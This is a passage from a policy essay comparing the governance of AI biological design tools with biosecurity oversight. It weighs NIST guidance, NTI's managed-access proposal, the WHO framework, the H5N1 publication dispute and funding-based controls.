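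The managers would get more specific help from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its draft guidance on managing misuse of dual-use foundation models, NIST AI 800-1, NIST asks developers to anticipate misuse, measure the risk, protect model weights from theft, manage the risk before deployment, watch for misuse afterwards, and be open about what they find. NIST added material on chemical and biological misuse in the second draft, from January 2025. But it wrote the guidance mainly for large general-purpose models, and the guidance is voluntary too.

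NTI recommends trying "managed access", a middle course between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model private, in which users get different degrees of access to a design tool. The company could offer ordinary functions through a website and reserve the riskier ones for researchers it has checked. NTI also suggests attaching information about a design's origin and purpose, so that a DNA supplier knows more about what it is making.

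If the company chose managed access, the WHO framework would become more useful again, because staff could review how people used the model, investigate incidents and close accounts. If the company published the weights, a later review could improve only the next release. The framework would therefore give the managers a sensible process for reaching a decision, but little help in working out which option to choose.

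### Objections to borrowing from biology

One objection is that a model has no fixed purpose, whereas an experiment has a protocol. A review committee can read a scientist's plans and ask for changes, but it can't read the plans of everyone who might use a model. Capability testing is a good answer to part of this objection, because a developer can find out whether a model can help make a virus more transmissible without knowing who would ask. But the result can go out of date when a user retrains the model or connects it to other software, so developers need to repeat the tests and to test the model together with the tools it will use. They also need some control over access, which partly substitutes for a protocol.

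Released model weights cannot be recalled, but biology has a similar problem with published papers, and biologists have argued for years about whether to publish dangerous results. In 2012, after a long dispute over the risks, two groups published experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu more transmissible. Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014), in *Antipodal Biosecurity?*, conclude from that episode that publication is probably the least practical stage to intervene, and that governments should review research when they fund it.

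Their argument, applied to AI, supports reviewing a model before training, when the developer can still change the data or design. Releasing a model's weights is riskier than publishing a paper, because people can run and modify the weights, whereas a reader still has to turn a paper into working experiments. This is a reason for stricter review before release, but the experience of governing biology research is still relevant.

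The comparison is weakest on funding. Smith and Kamradt-Scott favour funding as a means of control because life scientists depend on public money and few projects need close attention. They cite figures from the US National Institutes of Health, which was supporting more than 50,000 projects a year. Fewer than 800 involved agents covered by the policy of the time, and reviewers classed only 10 of the projects funded outside the agency's own laboratories as dual-use research of concern. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't need research grants, so the threat of losing them has little effect.

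Funders have more influence over biological design tools because many of them come from universities. Governments would need other powers over private developers. The United States briefly had one under a 2023 executive order, which required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10²³ computing operations. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. The EU has binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models, but it exempts models used only for scientific research and partly exempts openly released ones. Most of these rules might therefore not apply to the protein-design company.

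A remaining objection is that WHO guidance is not binding. In 2014, Smith and Kamradt-Scott argued that WHO tended to follow its member states and lacked the resources and the will to govern research. The 2022 framework gave countries much more guidance but still left them to decide whether to follow it.

Voluntary guidance can be useful, and AI developers' own policies are mostly voluntary too. But a company such as Anthropic can apply its policy to its own models the same day, while WHO has to persuade others to act. Governments could write parts of the framework into law or funding conditions, as Zhang proposes for biology research.

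That now seems unlikely to start in the United States, which gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO and left in January 2026. American companies can still use the framework, but the government with the most direct authority over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer belongs to the organisation that wrote it.
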